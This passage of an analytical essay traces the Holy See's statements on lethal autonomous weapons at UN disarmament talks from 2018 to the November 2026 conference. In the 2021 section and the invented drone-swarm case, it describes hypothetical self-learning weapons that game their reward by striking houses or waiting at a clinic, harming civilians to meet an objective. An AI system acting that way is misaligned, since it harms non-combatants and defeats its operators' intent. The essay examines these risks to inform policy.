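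This answers the question as he worded it, but some of the worry remains. Estonia accepted that commanders may rely on an autonomous weapon only if they are confident that it will not lead to breaches of the law, but the Martens Clause is meant for situations that the rules did not anticipate. Suppose a commander releases a weapon that will choose its own targets for a week. An attack on the fifth day could be permitted by every written rule and still be plainly inhumane, and no person would be in a position to notice. The worry is much smaller for a weapon that flies for ten minutes towards a known radar station.

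Kayser and Beck wrote that, to their knowledge, the Holy See made no statement at the 2019 sessions of the expert group. This is incorrect. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists the Holy See among the speakers on 26 March. Kayser and Beck worked from texts that were online or that delegations had sent them, and according to Mauri, the Holy See's statement was not on the UN website.

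### Mauri's case that the weapons are already illegal

Mauri offers a detailed legal defence of the Holy See's position, but he also took part in its delegation to the expert group. In his acknowledgments, he thanks the head of the delegation and Dominique Lambert, the philosopher whose essays Jurkovič had drawn on. He states that his opinions do not necessarily reflect the Holy See's.

He starts from the idea that the law of war has always limited how one may kill an enemy, and that the notion of humanity behind those limits develops over time. It first concerned physical suffering, and grew in the twentieth century to include human rights and dignity. Lawyers took it for granted that a human decided on each killing, so they never wrote the requirement down. Now that machines could kill without that decision, he argues, humanity requires human deliberation in every use of lethal force against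 a person, and the Martens Clause gives that requirement legal effect even without a treaty. He does not extend the argument to weapons that attack objects, such as missile defences.

The land mine, which Crux in passing calls the first autonomous weapon, is an exception to the premise about killing. A mine kills whoever steps on it, without anyone choosing the victim. Governments that found this intolerable had to write a treaty banning mines, and they did not persuade the states that stayed out of it that mines were already illegal.

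Mauri also goes further than the statements he defends. A "compass for our work" is a guide for negotiations, and Jurkovič implied that the parties did not yet have a prohibition when he asked them to decide on one.

Mauri considers three objections and concedes the first, that no weapon has ever been banned on the basis of the clause alone. He explains that written law is usually sufficient, so the clause takes direct effect only in the rare case where written law does not apply. This is coherent, but he has no example of such a case. Cassese's version, which he also relies on, would require a strong shared conviction among states. Mauri counts only 30 states that were calling for a prohibition by October 2019, about a quarter of the number of parties to the CCW.

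The second objection is that "public conscience" can mean whatever the speaker wants. Mauri's own history includes an example. In 1139 a Church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians because, he explains, a chivalric society could not tolerate a weapon with which peasants could shoot down knights. Those who condemned it were no doubt sincere, but they were protecting a social order. Mauri answers that very different traditions now reach the same conclusion about autonomous killing. He cites Kantian ethics, the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that nobody can be human in isolation, and the Catholic belief that God made every person in his image. The agreement is impressive, but it is among scholars who already oppose the weapons. It would carry more weight if he had also shown what soldiers or the wider public think.

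The third objection is that a treaty would be redundant if the clause already forbade the weapons. Mauri replies that written and unwritten law can coexist, and that a clear text gives more certainty and is more likely to influence what states do. He recalls that the Holy See's delegate to the UN conference on the law of treaties in 1968 welcomed the gradual absorption of natural law into written law because it made the law more precise.

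This is his best reply, and it seems legally sufficient, since states often write down rules they already regard as binding. The objection still has some political force. Kayser and Beck report that in March 2019 the Netherlands called weapons beyond meaningful human control "already prohibited under existing international law" and concluded that a new binding instrument was unnecessary. A diplomat who follows Mauri's argument may give states that oppose such an instrument a reason not to negotiate one.

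### The eleven guiding principles

In August 2018 the expert group affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", and in 2019 it added one on human-machine interaction. The yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, prints the final set. In short:

1. Humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including any autonomous ones.
2. Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
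3. Interaction between humans and machines, at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that its use complies with the law (the 2019 addition).
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
5. States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
6. Those who develop or acquire the weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
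7. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider using the technology to help them comply with humanitarian law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.
10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate forum, and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

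The second principle matches what Jurkovič had said about responsibility in 2017 and 2018, and the ninth is close to his warning against an "electronic personality" for robots. The parties also agreed that "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide their work, alongside international law. Many other delegations had argued for human responsibility, so the Holy See's influence here is hard to judge.

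The Holy See got neither a prohibition nor any mention of the Martens Clause. The first principle refers to the "potential development and use" of the weapons, which suggests that states expected to regulate them. The eighth reflects the United States' argument in April 2018 that the weapons could have humanitarian benefits. The third leaves open when the human contribution must occur, so a government could point to careful programming and testing done years before an attack. That falls well short of having a person deliberate over each use of lethal force.

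The principles also gave opponents of a treaty an alternative to support. France told the group in March 2019 that a binding instrument would be "premature and counterproductive", and France and Germany proposed a political declaration based on the principles. Human Rights Watch called further guiding principles without new law "completely insufficient".

The Holy See's delegate spoke again on 20 August 2019, when the group discussed its draft recommendations, but no text of the intervention appears to be public. Under the draft, talks on a "normative and operational framework" would continue for two more years. The word "development" was in brackets because delegations had not agreed on it. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2019) lists no intervention by the Holy See at the November meeting, where the parties endorsed the eleven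 principles.

In 2020 the chair collected commentaries on how to put them into practice. Twenty-four states submitted their own, including Russia, China and the United States. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) lists neither a commentary nor a working paper from the Holy See. In August, Brazil submitted a paper with working definitions of human control, a term the Holy See's mission had tried to define in 2016.

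## 2021 to 2026: the statements after Jurkovič left, and what states decided

The expert group's mandate ran out at the end of 2021, and the talks reached a critical juncture that year, according to SIPRI. Jurkovič had left Geneva by mid-2021. The Holy See's mission made a statement to the group in August, but press reports of it do not include the speaker's name. In December Monsignor John Putzer spoke as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission in the ambassador's absence.

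Putzer addressed the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which ran from 13 to 17 December. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists the Holy See in the general exchange on Tuesday 14 December. That day, according to Radio Veritas Asia, Putzer called it "scandalous" for military spending to keep rising during a pandemic. He spoke about autonomous weapons the next day.

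### Swarms, biased data and drift

On 3 August 2021 the Holy See's mission warned the expert group about swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones, small aircraft that destroy themselves when they strike. Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) reported that the mission thought using them in cities could be very dangerous for civilians.

One problem was bias. A drone that learned to recognise fighters from a limited set of examples may instead be detecting something that happened to appear with fighters in those examples, such as a type of vehicle. The mission called such a bias "unidentified", meaning that the people who launch the drone may not know about it.

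The other was that a weapon which goes on learning could "deviate" into attacking non-combatants "in order to maximize efficiency", which would break the rule of distinction. For example, if its designers reward it for silencing enemy fire quickly, it might learn that hitting the houses around a gun works faster than finding the gun.

The mission said that self-learning "necessarily" makes a weapon somewhat unpredictable. This is true of a weapon that keeps learning in the field, but an army can freeze the software after training and test the fixed version. That version may still misjudge an unfamiliar street, but it will not keep changing. Freezing the software does not remove bias, so the warning about bias is the stronger of the two. Both warnings concern how well the machine performs, and as Mauri points out about unreliable technology, engineers could in principle remove the problem.

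The mission made two further arguments that do not depend on how well the weapons perform. It said that the law of war calls for "interpretation, good faith and prudential judgment", and it considered people irreplaceable for this. It also repeated Jurkovič's 2018 claim that morality forbids some conduct that no rule mentions, and added "experience and soldierly virtues" to the sources of such limits. The addition was sensible, since there were many military advisers in the room. Catholic Review said in its opening sentence that the weapons violate treaties, but the mission claimed only that they could.

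The Holy See reused some of Jurkovič's wording after he left. The sentence about preventing an arms race quoted in National Catholic Register's *Vatican* comes from his November 2018 speech, with "promptly" changed to "urgently".

### "Adequate, meaningful, and consistent"

The Holy See submitted a working paper to the December conference, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3). The title borrows "normative and operational framework" from the expert group, which used the phrase for what it was meant to produce. UNODA lists the paper under 20 December, three days after the conference closed. It gives the same date for papers from China and the Red Cross, so this is probably when the UN issued them.

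The Holy See's central demand was for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision over weapon systems". Putzer explained the three adjectives in his speech, which Zengarini reported for Vatican News in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales later restated the working paper's explanation, which differs slightly from Putzer's, in *The Church’s call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity*.

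| Adjective | Putzer's explanation | The bishops' restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Only this supervision can preserve ethical principles and ensure compliance with humanitarian law | A human operator manages the system, because applying the law takes a grasp of context that algorithms cannot supply |
| Meaningful | "Reference to the human person" guides research, development and use, even where no specific rule applies | A human has input at every stage of research, development and use |
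| Consistent | The weapon can never contradict the main purpose or result that "the human authority" has prescribed | The weapon can never contradict what the operator has prescribed |

The most important difference is over the meaning of "meaningful". Putzer tied the word to the Martens Clause and seems to have meant that concern for human beings should govern a weapon's whole life. The bishops ask for human input at each stage, which is easier to check and much easier to satisfy, because every weapon has had human designers.

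### An illustration: a drone swarm sent into a town

In an invented case, a commander sends forty small explosive drones into a town held by enemy fighters to destroy, over the next two hours, any truck carrying a mounted gun. The drones find and attack the trucks on their own. One operator watches them on a screen and can call off any or all of them.

Whether this supervision is adequate depends largely on time. If a drone takes eight seconds from recognising a truck to hitting it, and several drones do so at once, the operator cannot examine each picture. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it. It added that limits set in advance become less useful as time passes, and that a person has to judge proportionality at the time of the attack. A street that was empty when the commander gave the order may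 be full of shoppers an hour later. Putzer explains that adequate supervision is meant to keep the attack lawful and ethical, but not whether that takes one operator for forty drones, one for each drone, or a human decision before every strike.

Suppose the engineers trained the drones on pictures from open desert, and plumbers in this town carry long pipes on their trucks. People chose the pictures, tested the drones and launched them, so the supervision was meaningful on the bishops' version. On Putzer's version, one would have to ask whether the engineers had the townspeople in mind when they chose the pictures. It is fair to ask an engineer that, but an inspector would struggle to turn the question into a rule.

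"Consistent" seems the firmest of the three, because it describes something the weapon must be unable to do, but it leaves some cases unclear. It would clearly exclude a swarm that switched from attacking trucks to attacking a bridge. But suppose the drones learn to wait outside a clinic because gun trucks stop there to unload the wounded. They are still destroying gun trucks, as ordered, and whether they have contradicted the commander depends on whether the order also told them to avoid the wounded. On a literal reading, a drone that breaks off its attack because it detects a child has also gone against the prescribed result, and the Holy See is very unlikely to have wanted to forbid that.

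Whether the three adjectives rule out this swarm depends on how strictly a government applies them. The mission's 2016 test was less flexible, and the swarm would fail it because nobody can know everything about an inhabited town in advance.

### What was new in December 2021

Jurkovič had asked the parties to prohibit the weapons, while Putzer asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument and focused on supervision. This made it easier for the Holy See to join states that wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The new request was also less clear than a call for prohibition, because a binding instrument can be weak.

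Two other requests seem to have been new, since neither appears in what Mauri or the press quote from Jurkovič. The first was a moratorium on developing and using the weapons while states negotiated. This would address a real problem, because the talks had already lasted more than seven years, which gave armies plenty of time to buy the weapons under discussion. But Zengarini and the bishops report no proposal for checking compliance, which would be hard. A drone that a pilot steers and one that picks its own targets can look identical from outside, and a software update can turn one into the other. States had also not agreed on which weapons a moratorium would cover.

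The other new request was for an international organisation for AI that would "facilitate, and ensure the right of all States to participate in" the fullest exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. This closely follows clauses in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the biological weapons convention, where access to peaceful technology is part of what states receive for giving up a weapon. The offer would appeal mainly to poorer countries. It gave the United States and Russia, which Zengarini names as investing heavily in the weapons, little reason to change their minds.

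### The Sixth Review Conference

Human Rights Watch (2021) asked the parties to adopt a mandate at the December conference to negotiate a new protocol or, if that failed, to begin negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible. The expert group had met the week before without agreeing on a way forward. Putzer told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed. Zengarini wrote that a majority of states favoured limits on autonomy in weapons, and named the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia among those whose resistance had slowed progress.

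The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate. The parties renewed the expert group for 2022 and told it to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures by consensus. They did not adopt the moratorium or set up the organisation.

### From warnings to battlefields

In August 2021 the mission had described swarms as a potential challenge. On 6 March 2023 Archbishop Fortunatus Nwachukwu, by then Permanent Observer, told the expert group that conflicts were becoming "playgrounds" for testing ever more sophisticated weapons, such as kamikaze and swarm drones. The English and Welsh bishops quote him and also cite a UN panel's March 2021 report on Libya. The panel described weapons there that users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. If the panel was right, a moratorium could no longer have been purely preventive by the time Putzer proposed it.

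Nwachukwu's successor, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, relied heavily on the 2021 paper, in which the Holy See had said that a machine cannot "think, feel, decide or be accountable" for what it does. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reported that Balestrero said almost the same to the expert group in March 2024. In August he cited the 2021 paper in a footnote to his remark that no set of algorithms could replicate moral judgment.

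The August speech, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024), is the more informative of the two. Balestrero supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with the law and then set "prohibitions and restrictions accordingly". He welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the chair's draft (the "rolling text") but asked for more clarity about what they meant. He also called for an immediate moratorium.

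Balestrero based his moral argument on a distinction that Pope Francis had drawn for the G7 leaders in June 2024. Machines make technical choices among options, but people can also decide, which means weighing values and duties as well as outcomes. The distinction helps answer the claim that a good enough calculation amounts to a judgment. It is less useful for supervising soldiers, because an officer who approves forty targets in a minute may only be choosing, in Francis's sense, and an observer could not easily tell.

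Balestrero took a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique", the public conscience to which the Martens Clause refers. The conference is weak evidence of that, since such events tend to attract people who already worry about these weapons. The number of governments asking for a treaty is better evidence. The Holy See was still one of them in May 2025, when its delegation in New York strongly supported a binding instrument to prohibit the weapons (Holy See, 2025).

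### The 2026 encyclical

On 25 February 2026 Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the call for an immediate moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body that includes all the nuclear powers. He also repeated the mission's earlier arguments about responsibility and the incentive to fight, and complained that a stalemate had long kept the Conference from negotiating anything (Crux, 2026). A month earlier, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered the armed forces to build more AI and autonomy into their planning and tactics.

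Pope Leo XIV gave the position more authority within the Church on 25 May, when he published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter of formal papal teaching. USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI*, a guide from the US bishops, quotes the encyclical's main rule on the subject, that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Leo asked for a clear chain of responsibility and for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", replacing the three adjectives from 2021. "Self-aware" presumably describes an operator who understands what he is approving, which addresses the difficulty in the swarm case more closely than "adequate" did.

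Leo went further in another sentence, writing that any technology that helps people attack "without seeing the face of human beings" lowers the moral threshold of conflict. Read literally, this also covers long-range artillery and piloted drones. It may well be true, but it is a criticism of most modern warfare, not of autonomous weapons in particular.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the encyclical in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) and counted 130 states that had expressed support for a binding instrument. It expected states meeting in Geneva in November to consider whether to open negotiations.

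### The draft that went to the November conference

By then the expert group had a text. The group's task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda published with the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). It could therefore write down what a treaty might contain without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

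The draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is even more open to interpretation than the Holy See's phrase. Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not prohibit weapons that inherently lack such control, or weapons that target people, and that the drafters had deleted a requirement for a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That requirement would have addressed much of what the mission had said about self-learning weapons in August 2021. Some of it seems to have been restored, because in the United Nations' automatic transcript for 2 September 2026 a delegate, apparently Mexico's, welcomes the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability.

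The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. The group adopted its report on 3 September. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia had heavily weakened it beforehand.

On 30 October, Leo himself told a meeting on AI at the Vatican that a person on a target list risks becoming a mere data point (Constantin, 2026, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*). He urged the states due to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban. He also said the world already knows many of the ethical principles and now needs international bodies with shared standards and independent oversight. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had made a similar appeal in August. Silverman (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target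 humans autonomously, in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

### The Holy See's paper of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. The Holy See submitted another working paper, dated 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes the paper's argument that machines can only calculate, while moral judgment involves conscience and "recognizing others as people". The encyclical has the same argument in nearly the same words. The Holy See also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides might interact in unforeseen ways and set off a rapid escalation that nobody could control. This could happen even if each side's weapons worked as designed.

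The Holy See's demands were more specific than in 2021. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a renewed call for a moratorium and a call for a "clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". A binding instrument would regulate other autonomous weapons, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

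The ban on targeting people, which Human Rights Watch had also been requesting since at least 2021, is narrower than the general prohibition Jurkovič had requested in 2018. It would still allow most missile defences. The ban on expected accidental casualties is stricter than the rule of proportionality, which tolerates some civilian deaths. The Holy See's rule would never allow an autonomous drone to strike a tank beside an occupied house, though a pilot might lawfully do so. It would therefore exclude nearly every autonomous weapon that carries explosives from use in towns, and more clearly than the three adjectives did.

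The Holy See also revived the proposal for an AI organisation. InfoVaticana describes it as a body to supervise the development of these weapons, a stronger role than the information exchange Putzer had proposed.

### What the parties decided

A clear majority at the conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count at the halfway point. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) puts the number of parties to the treaty at 128, so roughly three quarters of them were in favour. The May count of 130 was probably higher because it included states outside the treaty and states that had expressed support elsewhere.

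Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By the evening of Thursday, the date on the Holy See's paper, every operative part of the proposal was in brackets, meaning states had not agreed to it. During the final night the majority gave up "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, then dropped any mention of binding force. At about two in the morning the text still included "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three that phrase and "negotiate" had been removed. The United States also opposed a negotiating mandate.

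The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They had also used the verb "elaborate" for the expert group's work in 2021. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. None of these reports mentions agreement on a moratorium.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped organise the Vatican meeting in October, called it "an empty agreement". The ministry has a point, since the group must now draft an instrument, whereas its previous task was only to collect elements of one. But Russia or the United States can still refuse to make that instrument binding. Løvold concludes that states which want a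 treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW.
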